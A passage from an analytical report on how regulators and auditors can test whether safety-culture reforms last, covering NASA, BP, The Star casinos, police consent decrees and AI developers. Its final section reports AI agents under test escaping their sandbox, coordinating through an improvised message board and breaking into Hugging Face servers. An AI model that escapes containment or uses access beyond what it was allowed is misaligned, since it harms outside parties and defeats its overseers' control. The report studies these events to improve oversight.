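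People who have left have less to fear from their old managers, so the auditor should interview some of them. Names should be drawn at random from a full list of leavers from the past 18 months, including contractors and people who moved to other sites. The list can also show whether workers who report hazards are more likely to leave. Suppose 40 of the plant's 300 workers had reported a hazard and 12 of them left, compared with 26 of the other 260. Workers who reported hazards would then have left at three times the rate of everyone else, 30 per cent against 10. They may simply have worked in the worst parts of the plant, so the auditor should compare people in the same crews and ask the leavers why they went.

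Former employees can hold grudges, their knowledge goes out of date, and some have signed agreements that they think forbid them to talk. Their accounts work best as leads that the auditor can check against records. The company can help by confirming in writing that no agreement prevents former employees from speaking to the auditor.

### Budgets and return visits

Budgets show whether a company has funded its promises. The plant needs £400,000 a year for its 200 repairs. If it announces a £500,000 safety programme and allocates £350,000 of that to consultants, surveys and training, the remaining £150,000 would pay for 75 repairs. The auditor can see before visiting the plant that most of the faults will go unrepaired unless the money comes from elsewhere. Comparing the approved budget with actual spending also shows what managers cut first when sales fell.

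Safety spending is still only an input. A company can waste a large budget, or spend less because it has repaired the worst equipment. Accountants can also make the programme look bigger by moving ordinary maintenance into it. The auditor should trace some of the spending to a particular repair.

None of these checks shows whether a change will last, so the auditor has to return a year or so later, after the project staff have gone, and repeat the same sampling and questions with new crews and newly chosen restarts. Schein's question about what newcomers learn is especially useful on this visit, because people who joined after the programme ended never attended its launch events. If the second engineer still goes to look at the valves, someone other than the project team must be maintaining the practice.

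The regulator has usually made its decision before a return visit, so it has to include the visit in the original agreement and pay for it. Regulators do not always follow up even on simpler matters. Safety+Health's *DOL OIG to OSHA* reports an official audit of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, for the 2015 fiscal year. The audit found that in about 16 per cent of cited cases, OSHA had not ensured that employers corrected the hazards adequately and on time. Inspectors had already found those hazards, and it is much easier to check whether a missing guard has been replaced than whether people's habits have changed.

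The plan can name these tests, but the auditor should choose which dates, decisions and people to examine, because Goodhart's law applies to these tests too.

### The Star

The Star Entertainment Group runs casinos in Sydney and Brisbane and on the Gold Coast. Like Crown, it had to reform after unethical conduct and crime at its properties. It began a remediation plan in October 2023 and had worked on more than 340 activities by September 2024, when it replaced the plan.

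The Star Entertainment Group's *Remediation Update* (2024) acknowledges that the plan had "over-emphasised the delivery of activities rather than outcomes". The company described its governance milestones as "tick box", and some milestones lacked clear and consistent completion criteria. Some were late, or did not meet the expectations of the independent assurer, KPMG, or of the special manager's team. These objections count in favour of the review arrangements, because milestones are stronger evidence when the reviewer accepting them has rejected others.

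The reset plan had 14 workstreams, 101 initiatives and 587 milestones. The final completion date moved from June 2026 to 2027, partly to allow time for KPMG's checks. The company also considered the findings of the Bell Two public inquiry, and gave priority to leadership and to how well the board, senior executives and middle managers operated. This was sensible because a culture programme is unlikely to persuade staff of something their leaders do not practise. The new priority also suggests that the changes in the first plan were in the wrong order.

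Admitting that a plan is not working is better evidence of candour than closing another milestone, but the admission is easier once outside reviewers have rejected some of the work. The update also still reported many outputs. Almost 800 leaders had taken the first module of a leadership course, and the company had reviewed more than 200 documents and ended up with 68 group-wide policies. These outputs don't show whether a manager on the casino floor would stop a profitable customer from gambling.

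Two years later, The Star Entertainment Group's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) said that Queensland and New South Wales had still not decided whether the company was suitable to hold its licences. In April 2026, 5,021 employees, or 63 per cent of those eligible, completed a culture survey. The company reported progress in several areas but said it needed to keep working on confidence in speaking up and on "consistent follow-through when concerns are raised". A good first step for an auditor is therefore to trace what happened after warnings were raised.

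The company's summary of the survey gives no scores. According to the summary, the survey established a baseline for the second year of the culture programme, although the company had already announced a "clear baseline" in 2024. A new baseline may suit a new phase of work, but any progress measured from it leaves out what happened in the first 18 months or so. The auditor should ask for the results of every survey since 2024, broken down by property.

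Budgets and costly decisions deserve as much attention, because the company is short of money. It made a statutory loss of A$307.3 million in the year to June 2026 and cut operating expenses by 7.9 per cent. In June its chief financial officer also became interim chief risk officer, so the same person is responsible for saving money and for warning the company about risk. The arrangement may be brief and harmless. An auditor could check by picking several expensive recommendations the risk staff have made since June and tracing what he decided about each.

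An auditor could also learn a lot from former employees. None of the seven executives listed in the annual report held their present post when the company reset the plan in 2024, and all four directors joined the board in October 2025 or later. The Star may have needed new leaders, but they cannot say from experience whether the earlier reforms changed anything in senior leadership. An auditor could ask their predecessors, who were there and no longer have to defend the plan.

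### Can paperwork change practice?

Paperwork may lead to real change, because a form that people first complete grudgingly may alter what they do. *Culture follows structure*, published by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, makes the best case for this. It argues that staff who stay silent in an unsafe system are adapting rationally to their surroundings, not showing poor values. It says that aviation, nuclear power and rail greatly reduced harm by building safety management into their formal structure and making it a regulatory requirement.

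The mechanism is plausible. A junior engineer who would never tell a supervisor "I don't trust you" can say "I can't sign until I've looked", because the form gives her a reason that isn't personal. If she finds a fault and her manager thanks her, the rule may start to become an assumption, as Schein describes. Staff can also quote a company's published commitments back to it.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement in those industries came from the formal requirements, since aircraft, reactors and signalling equipment also got better. Structures can also remain on paper for a long time. *Culture Follows Structure*, from the healthcare quality body HQIP, describes a familiar sequence of inquiry, recommendations, partial implementation and recurrence. It attributes this pattern to functions that nobody clearly defines or owns, which supports the case for better structures but also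 shows how often organisations fail to put them into practice.

*Safety Culture and Human Factors in Foreign Object Management in Surgery* describes a hospital where better audit results could reflect either real change or paper compliance. After audits showed poor use of its surgical checklist, the hospital changed the documents and ran education sessions for staff. Reported compliance rose to 90 per cent for the checks at sign-in, 100 per cent for the pause before surgery and 78 per cent at sign-out, the stage that refers to the count of items used. But only 15 per cent of the audits are observational. Most are retrospective, and a tick on a completed form cannot show how carefully the team counted. The study suggests a follow-up to see whether the process has changed as well as the figures.

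How people experience an audit probably affects its outcome. *Important factors for effective patient safety governance auditing* reports that healthcare staff can treat an audit as a box-ticking exercise when they see it only as a means of control, and that they are more likely to take part when they can learn from it. An auditor who tells a night crew what happened to a valve they reported may help cause the change the audit is meant to detect. That is good for safety, but it makes any improvement in the next audit harder to credit to the company.

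The objection is a reason to test for change more than once and to avoid failing a company just because its first year produced mostly documents. If the restart form is changing behaviour, the gate log should show more second engineers entering the unit in the second year than in the first, and some of them should be finding faults. The auditor can also ask whether anyone has used the form to stop a restart. If engineers have signed it for three years and nobody can remember it being used that way, the regulator has little reason to expect a different result in the fourth year.

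## Have organisations that passed these tests stayed changed?

Regulators rarely go back to check an organisation's culture after they have closed the case. Davis-Besse's five years of outside assessments and Commonwealth Bank's later sustainability reviews are exceptions. Most evidence on whether change lasts comes from later accidents at the same organisation and from some research on American police departments. NASA, the US space agency, has one of the longest records.

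### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam had hit the wing during launch, and engineers who wanted pictures of the damage could not persuade managers to get them. Investigators concluded that NASA's history and culture had contributed to the accident as much as any technical failure.

NASA gave itself six months to make measurable progress on its culture, a year to transform it significantly and three years to achieve broad change across the agency. Early in 2004 it hired Behavioral Science Technology (BST), a Californian consultancy, which had 30 days to diagnose the culture and write a plan.

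BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) took its baseline from a survey that 45 per cent of NASA employees answered. Contractors, who did much of the work on the shuttle, did not receive it. Compared with the 222 organisations in BST's database, NASA ranked near the top for willingness to raise a safety problem with a colleague, but only at the 62nd percentile for raising one with managers and the 46th for whether employees felt that the organisation cared about them. Executives rated management's credibility at 3.79 out of 5, and staff with no management role rated it at 3.28. People who would not name their unit gave scores about a quarter of a point below average, and BST suspected that others with the same fears had not replied.

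Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) quotes a senior NASA official's response to the results: "If we can't change the people, we'll change out the people."

BST spent five months at three locations with about 3,600 employees in total. It coached senior managers, gave all managers feedback from colleagues and two days of training, and had observers record whether managers did things like encourage open discussion. Then it repeated the survey. *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Employment and Workplace Safety Subcommittee* (Krause, Stricoff and Bianco, 2008), the consultants' own account, reports that scores rose on every basic scale at all three locations.

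| Location | Scores at the start | Response, February 2004 | Response, September 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Research Center | Below NASA's average | 32.4% | 65.2% |
| Stennis Space Center | Below NASA's average | 45.2% | 71.5% |
| Johnson Space Center (two directorates) | Above NASA's average | 52.6% | 45.8% |

Glenn and Stennis had the most room to improve, so their scores might have risen anyway. That explanation fits Johnson less well, because its scores rose from a high starting point. Changes in who replied probably don't explain the results either, since scores rose both where the response rate went up and where it went down. But BST repeated the survey only in the groups it had worked with, so the results can't separate the effect of its work from any recovery in morale across the whole agency as the shuttle prepared to fly again.

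The gains were also larger among managers than among the people they managed. At Johnson, 52 per cent of the managers who left comments described a specific improvement. Among other staff who commented, 22 per cent described one and another 22 per cent had seen no change. Krause and colleagues expected this gap after six months because the programme had started with managers, but it meant that the people whose warnings had gone unheard before the accident were the least convinced.

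BST designed the programme, delivered it and measured the results. In its press release (SpaceNews, *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey*), BST announced "solid, measurable progress" and said the process was working faster than in many organisations. According to Government Executive's *NASA cancels $10 million culture change contract* (2005), BST's February 2005 progress report was more cautious, noting that a significant segment of staff at the pilot sites saw no change.

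NASA ended the contract in June 2005, 16 months into a three-year campaign, after paying about US$4.5 million of a possible US$10 million. The administrator who started the programme had resigned in February, and his successor, Mike Griffin, arrived in April. ISHN's *NASA pulls plug on culture change contract* reports that the work had not yet reached most NASA personnel, and that training for safety managers and shuttle inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center stopped about halfway through. Griffin's spokesman said that NASA could do much of the work in-house. Some of it continued, at least at first. Jenkins (2005), in *NASA Internal Memo*, told staff at the Langley Research Center that their culture effort would go on without the consultants.

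In its first report, BST had warned NASA against treating culture as a project with an end date. It speculated that this approach was why the improvement in safety climate after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 had not lasted.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, all without losing a crew. That is less reassuring than it sounds. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been:

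(111 ÷ 113)²² = 0.68, or 68 per cent

A decision in June 2006 is more informative. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both formally opposed the next shuttle launch because of the risk from foam. Griffin overruled them and publicly explained why. Whether or not he was right, two senior officials had put their objections on the record while the schedule was tight.

### Starliner

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, on a test flight planned for eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. NASA spent the summer deciding whether to bring the crew home in Starliner. In September NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

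NASA published an independent team's report on the flight in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The team relied on 66 interviews for the section on organisation, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Some people felt they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. BST had listed the same reversal among the failings behind Columbia. Schedule pressure had also returned. Over the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, because the date kept slipping slightly.

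In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) sees the same pattern that he and two colleagues saw when they studied Columbia in 2003. He quotes the investigation team's finding that managers seemed to have made up their minds before hearing every view, which led to "organizational silence". According to Aerospace America, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that investigations after Starliner's earlier flights had often stopped short of the cause or accepted a fault as unexplained.

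The Starliner case is not enough to conclude that the reforms of 2004 failed. Starliner belonged to a different programme, run 20 years later and largely by different people, and NASA had cancelled the culture programme before it was finished. The crew also came home safely. Tribou reports in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that NASA's standing safety panel commended the agency's handling of the mission in its review of 2024. According to NASA, the panel later called for the agency to declare mishaps promptly, so its view seems to have become less favourable as more information emerged.

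The passage that Roberto quotes suggests that one reform did last. Columbia's investigators had recommended a technical authority independent of programme managers, and NASA still had such authorities in 2024. Engineers outside the Starliner programme, including these authorities, felt that managers ignored them, and it took a "governance intervention" to get more analysis done before the decision on the crew. Formal rules seem to have achieved what open discussion in the meetings could not. This fits HSSIB's argument that culture follows structure, although here the structure had been in place for nearly two decades and the culture had not changed very much.

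### BP after Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. Federal accident investigators urged BP to appoint an independent panel, which was chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel found serious problems with safety culture at all five of BP's American refineries. It criticised BP for treating low rates of personal injury as evidence that the refineries were under control, although the rate of falls and cuts is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

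The panel's ten recommendations, published in January 2007, covered leadership, management systems, expertise, culture, accountability, support for line managers, indicators, auditing, monitoring by the board and a goal of leading the industry. The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. BP chose Duane Wilson, a former refining executive who had sat on the panel. He knew the refineries well, but he was also judging a programme he had helped to design. In his yearly reports, he described both progress and a good deal of unfinished work.

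In October 2009 OSHA proposed a penalty of US$87.4 million, its largest until then. Of this, US$56.7 million was for 270 alleged failures to correct hazards as BP had promised in a settlement after the explosion. The rest was for 439 alleged new violations. BP disputed the findings, but in August 2010 it agreed to pay US$50.6 million over the unfinished repairs. After four years, BP still had not satisfied OSHA even on repairs at the site of the explosion, which casts doubt on how much the better leadership and systems had achieved there.

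By then BP had suffered a worse disaster. On 20 April 2010 its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day. They were there partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work, a measure the Baker panel had told BP not to rely on.

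Macondo is stronger evidence against the culture of BP's board than against that of its refineries. The panel had looked only at refineries, the well belonged to BP's exploration division, and another company's employees ran the rig. A plan can't be expected to change a workplace it doesn't cover. But BP's board was responsible for both divisions, and for three years it had received reports on a mistake that its drilling managers were still making. If the board had understood that the lesson applied to rare disasters in general, it should have asked how the drilling division measured its own risks.

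The refineries' later record is hard to follow because BP sold Texas City in 2013. In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, another of the five the panel had examined. This was 15 years after the panel's report, long enough for most of the managers who took part in the reforms to have left.

### Police departments under supervision

Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to investigate police departments for a pattern of violating people's rights. If it finds one, it can negotiate a consent decree, a reform agreement that a federal judge enforces, usually with an outside monitor's help. A decree sets requirements for areas such as the use of force, complaints and training. Several dozen departments have made reform agreements with the Justice Department, so researchers can compare supervised departments with others, which nobody could do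 at NASA or BP.

Researchers usually subtract the change in the comparison departments from the change in the supervised ones. Suppose killings by police fall from ten a year to six in the supervised departments, and from ten to nine in the comparison departments. The researchers would then attribute three fewer killings a year to supervision, instead of four. This method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without supervision.

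Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall (2017) studied civil rights lawsuits in 23 places whose police came under federal oversight at different times. They estimated that lawsuits fell by 23 to 36 per cent. Li Sian Goh (2020) estimated that killings by police fell by 29 per cent in places with both a consent decree and a court-appointed monitor, and found no clear effect from weaker interventions. Killings are a better measure than lawsuits, because the number of lawsuits also depends on lawyers and publicity, but most departments have too few killings in a year to reveal a trend.

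Reform can also do harm. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) examined crime after federal investigations of police departments began. In most cities, homicides and other crime fell slightly. In five cities where the investigation followed a notorious incident, such as a death that people had watched on video, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. They thought the most likely reason was that officers had sharply reduced their contact with the public. A department in that position could report fewer complaints and less use of force partly because its officers were doing less. Measures of police conduct therefore need to be compared with police activity, just as near-miss reports need to be compared with a log of how often something went wrong.

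Researchers know much less about what happens after supervision ends. Joshua Chanin (2015) followed departments beyond that point and found that some had kept their improvements better than others. In 2016, eight years after monitoring ended in Washington, DC, the city's auditor commissioned a review. It found that most of the reforms on the use of force had survived, but that investigations of force had become less thorough. This review is one of the few real tests in any field of whether changes last, and its findings are fairly encouraging. However, the reviewer, Michael Bromwich, had also been the original monitor, so he was partly assessing changes he had once approved.

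Other departments never reach that test. Oakland's police agreed in 2003 to reforms that were supposed to take about five years, but the department was still under supervision two decades later. Supervision can also end for reasons unrelated to a department's progress. In May 2025 the Justice Department abandoned its agreements with Minneapolis and Louisville before a judge had approved them.

### Why the record is hard to read

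Regulators usually step in after a bad year, and the next year would often have been better anyway. This effect, called regression to the mean, can be large. If 100 identical police departments each averaged ten serious complaints a year, with only chance making one year differ from another, the worst five in the year the government picked them would have had about 17 complaints each. The next year they would average ten again, a fall of about 40 per cent without any reform.

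Choosing departments on five years of complaints instead of one reduces the illusory fall to just under a quarter, which is still close to the effects in the studies of consent decrees. Those effects may still be real, because real departments differ in more than luck and the researchers did not simply compare one bad year with the next. But a comparison group corrects for the illusory fall only if its departments had been doing about as badly as the supervised ones, and few departments do as badly as the worst.

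Changes of leadership also make it hard to tell what a plan achieved. BP got a new chief executive in 2007, within months of the Baker report. William Bratton took over the Los Angeles police in 2002, the year after its consent decree began, and the department's later improvement could be due to him, to the decree, or to the city's decision to appoint someone like him because of the decree. At NASA, a change of administrator helped to end the programme. New leaders are often part of the response to a scandal, so no statistical method can fully separate their effect from the plan's.

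Every case lacks evidence of what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, but organisations could estimate it more often than they do. NASA surveyed all its centres by email in February 2004 and worked with only some of them until September. Sending the second survey to every centre would have provided a comparison group at very little cost. NASA could also have chosen at random which of several similar directorates went first. A regulator may be unwilling to delay the programme at a dangerous plant, but most large programmes reach different sites at different times anyway.

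### Two readings of the same cases

An optimistic reading is that the relapses happened where reform was incomplete. NASA cancelled its programme before most employees had taken part, and BP's panel never looked at drilling. In the police studies, killings fell most clearly where a court and a monitor enforced the changes. If the shock of being investigated fully explained that fall, investigations without enforcement should have worked too. In Washington, most of the reforms were still in place years after the monitor left. When NASA had to decide how to bring Starliner's crew home, it kept testing and then chose the safer option, whereas in 2003 its managers had not obtained the pictures of Columbia.

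A sceptic would reply that any relapse can be excused by saying the programme hadn't got that far. If BP had really learned to distrust injury rates, its managers would have applied that lesson in the drilling division without waiting for a second panel. NASA silenced or discounted its engineers before Challenger and again before Columbia, and investigators found much the same in 2024, after two rounds of reform. With Starliner, NASA had a second spacecraft available, so it was much easier to be cautious than it would have been in 2003. Most of the gains in policing appeared while a judge was watching, when people would behave better whatever they believed.

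None of these cases contains good evidence that an organisation's shared assumptions changed and stayed changed, and NASA's is fairly good evidence that old ones can return or were never replaced. The case for lasting change is stronger for behaviour, at least under supervision, and for rules and independent posts that survive a change of leader. If that is right, a regulator should put more of a plan's effort into who has the power to stop a launch or a restart, and less into workshops. Researchers could test whether reforms last without supervision by comparing police departments ten years after their monitors left with departments that had similar histories but never had a monitor.

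## What is known about safety culture at AI developers, and who can examine it?

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders know about their safety culture mainly from ratings of company documents, complaints by staff and accounts of incidents. None of the people who produced this evidence had the kind of access O'Bryan had at Crown. Developers still face a familiar conflict between safety and other aims, because one that stops a test or delays a model loses time while its competitors carry on.

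### Scores for documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. A safety framework is a policy describing how a developer will find and limit catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

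Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75 per cent, because it wrote in its framework that it embeds "risk-aware practices" in the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers, interviews engineering teams about early signs of risk, and runs regular safety drills.

A score of 75 per cent means that a document covers the subject well and in some detail. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a framework contained a commitment, but could not check whether the commitment was well designed or whether the company kept it. The chemical plant from earlier sections would also score 75 per cent if it put the same three statements in its safety policy, even if the second engineer never left the control room. A developer whose engineers stopped a risky test every week would score zero if its framework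 did not mention culture.

The next-highest scores show how little the criterion requires. Anthropic got 50 per cent for mandatory training in information security, and xAI got 50 per cent for saying that it may survey employees about future developments in AI. Training is an output, and xAI would be asking employees for forecasts, not whether they feel able to object.

The scores are still useful as a list of promises to check. An auditor could ask Nvidia when it held its last drill and what it changed afterwards. Comparing versions of a framework can also show where a developer has weakened its commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced several firm commitments with statements of what it "may" do.

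SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which then came third overall. The researchers disclose this, but their assessment has the same weakness as those at BP and Commonwealth Bank, where reviewers assessed reforms they had helped shape.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more evidence. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected company documents, research and news reports, and sent a survey to nine developers, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the developers in six areas. For governance and accountability, the area closest to culture, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F.

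On the institute's scale, a B means a company has defined roles and accountability measures, with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency. The published grade is an average of the reviewers' grades, and reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked. An A and a C would average to the same grade as two Bs, and individual grades are confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed.

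The institute acknowledges that it had to assume official company statements were true, and that the index's focus on documented practices may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Two of the ten indicators for information sharing measure whether a developer answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could do neither and still take its employees' warnings seriously.

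A safety rating can miss problems that a developer has not made public. The index's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. By then, a team inside OpenAI had noticed that models under test were getting out onto the internet, but the reviewers could not have known this because it became public only in August. They did identify a related weakness. OpenAI had disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use", and the reviewers warned that this period went largely unassessed. The agents that broke into another company's servers in July were mostly running on a model that OpenAI used only internally.

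### What staff can report, and what happens to them

No framework shows how managers treat a warning. Employees can describe this, but only if they can speak safely. The Future of Life Institute therefore scored whistleblowing policies on 29 items, such as who may report a concern and who investigates it. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of ten, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy, so the institute relied on survey answers and related documents for the others.

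Companies with similar averages differ in ways that would matter to an employee. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic got zero for both. Anthropic got full marks for letting an anonymous reporter exchange messages with investigators, and OpenAI got zero.

All nine developers scored zero on measuring how well their reporting systems work, monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation, and having an outsider certify the system. The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so some developers may do these things privately. But without such checks, outsiders cannot tell whether a policy protects anyone.

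The two ratings also disagree about the same companies.

| Developer | Commitments on speaking up in the safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Quality of whistleblowing policy (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 out of 10 |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 out of 10 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 out of 10 |

Most of this comes from which documents the raters read. In its framework, xAI promises to protect whistleblowers, but the company has no public policy with the details. OpenAI's framework mentions a policy but contains no promise not to retaliate. That promise is in the policy itself, so the institute gave it full marks on that point. An employee would learn very little from either number about whether it is safe to complain.

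In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the executive in charge of the framework to the board. But the institute later gave Anthropic's policy zero on whether it had a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Anthropic may not have kept the promise in full, or the institute may have wanted more than a route to the board. An auditor would have to compare the policy with the promise to find out.

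The institute's example of good practice in reporting culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. This is a modest standard, close to the average in Mercer's Australian data and to the result at Davis-Besse. The index's entries on reporting culture cite no such survey for any of the nine developers, so they lack the basic figure that O'Bryan had for Crown.

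The index relies instead on known disputes. Meta is the clearest case of a company whose conduct undermines its policy. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, wrote a memoir critical of Meta, and the company used a non-disparagement agreement against her, a contract that forbids a former employee to criticise the company. An emergency arbitration ruling stops her from promoting the book, and she faces a penalty of US$50,000 for each breach. Her case is not about AI safety, but a Meta engineer worried about a model would probably take note of it.

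Other cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The order of events does not show that her opposition was the cause. An engineer at Google DeepMind claims that he was dismissed for protesting against military work, which Google denies. A tribunal rejected all the claims of another Google employee, who had reported a sales manager's conduct.

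At OpenAI, safety-related resignations and a dispute over the terms for leavers led to a public campaign in 2024 for a "right to warn". The disputed terms included non-disparagement clauses and provisions under which leavers could lose their shares in the company, which gave them a strong reason to keep quiet. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, and the index found no known retaliation cases there since the summer of 2025.

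However, a lack of reported cases is weak evidence of a good culture. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral also have none, and all three got an F for governance. Their employees may have nothing to complain about, may be afraid to complain, or may have complained without any journalist noticing. Large companies have more employees who could bring a case, so Google's longer list does not show that it treats its staff worse.

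### What the Hugging Face breach disclosed about OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and OpenAI tests them in sandboxes, closed environments that should keep them away from outside systems. OpenAI's report on the incident, dated 26 August, contains evidence about how its staff responded to warnings.

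According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move around OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

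Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, 24 days after the on-call staff let the test continue.

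This sequence is more informative than any of the ratings because it includes a decision where safety conflicted with finishing the work. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, and people understood enough to trace the alert, but they then had to decide whether to interrupt a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

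Still, one bad decision does not show how the on-call staff usually behaved. If they had handled 100 alerts that month and stopped 15 tests, their judgement on 27 June would look like a mistake by people who were willing to stop tests, but if they had stopped none, it would look like a habit. Outsiders could not tell which it was unless OpenAI published such figures. It would also help to know whether the team that noticed the escape in May told the people on call in June, and whether anyone who stopped a test would have had to justify the delay to a manager.

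OpenAI's technical report set out a four-part plan covering security and containment, monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and incident response. It did not cover safety culture. OpenAI described the report as focusing on technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. The blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the report for containing essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The criticism is fair because the on-call staff's reasons are the best available evidence about the culture.

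Most of the promised changes are repairs that an auditor could verify. CyberScoop lists tighter limits on network access, isolation of risky projects, closer monitoring of models' reasoning and alerts to staff within 30 minutes of a problem. The network repairs should make another escape harder regardless of what anyone at OpenAI believes about safety. Faster alerts may help less, because on 27 June staff received an alert and decided to carry on. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI also promised to slow the growth of its models' capabilities when its safeguards need time to catch up. That promise bears more directly on culture because the company would have to sacrifice something to keep it.

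OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices over a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

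Those conclusions concern the agents. According to a post by Greenblatt (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July. The investigators could therefore examine how about 1,200 agents behaved that week, but not the two episodes that reveal most about OpenAI's staff, which occurred in late May and on 27 June. The investigators also had little time on site. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would spend 144 hours there, about 3 per cent of the time spent on the extra inspections at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

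METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the questions would include whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. These are good questions, but even this proposal is mainly about why a model misbehaved. To learn why the test continued, an investigator would also have to interview the people on call and their managers.

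### Examiners the developer chooses

The investigators had access to OpenAI because the company invited them. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, a reader blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms of access. The reader wanted a neutral investigator with the powers of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and a law requiring such an investigation after serious incidents. Access by invitation is better than no access, but the company can choose the subject, dates and length of the visit.

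Some developers have promised regular reviews. The Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed provided for an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but need not examine whether employees felt able to object or whether the procedures reduced risk. Anthropic's later framework also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Seven of the 12 companies had nothing in their frameworks about internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

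According to the institute's index, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their external testers. This limits the testers' independence, just as Commonwealth Bank's fees limited Promontory's.

Developers can rewrite these promises, so the promises do not bind them for long. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from the framework it released in February 2026, and explained its reasons at length. The institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause, and that some developers now made a pause depend on what competitors do. Because a compliance auditor checks against the version in force, a developer could pass the audit after continuing work it had once promised to stop, much as the chemical plant could meet its milestone by lowering the target in month 17.

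### American state laws

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives some of these promises legal force. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to US$1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues write that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This part of the law holds developers to policies they wrote themselves, which may encourage them to promise less. For example, a developer could write that it "may" rather than "will" stop a test when an agent escapes, and it would then comply even if it let the test continue.

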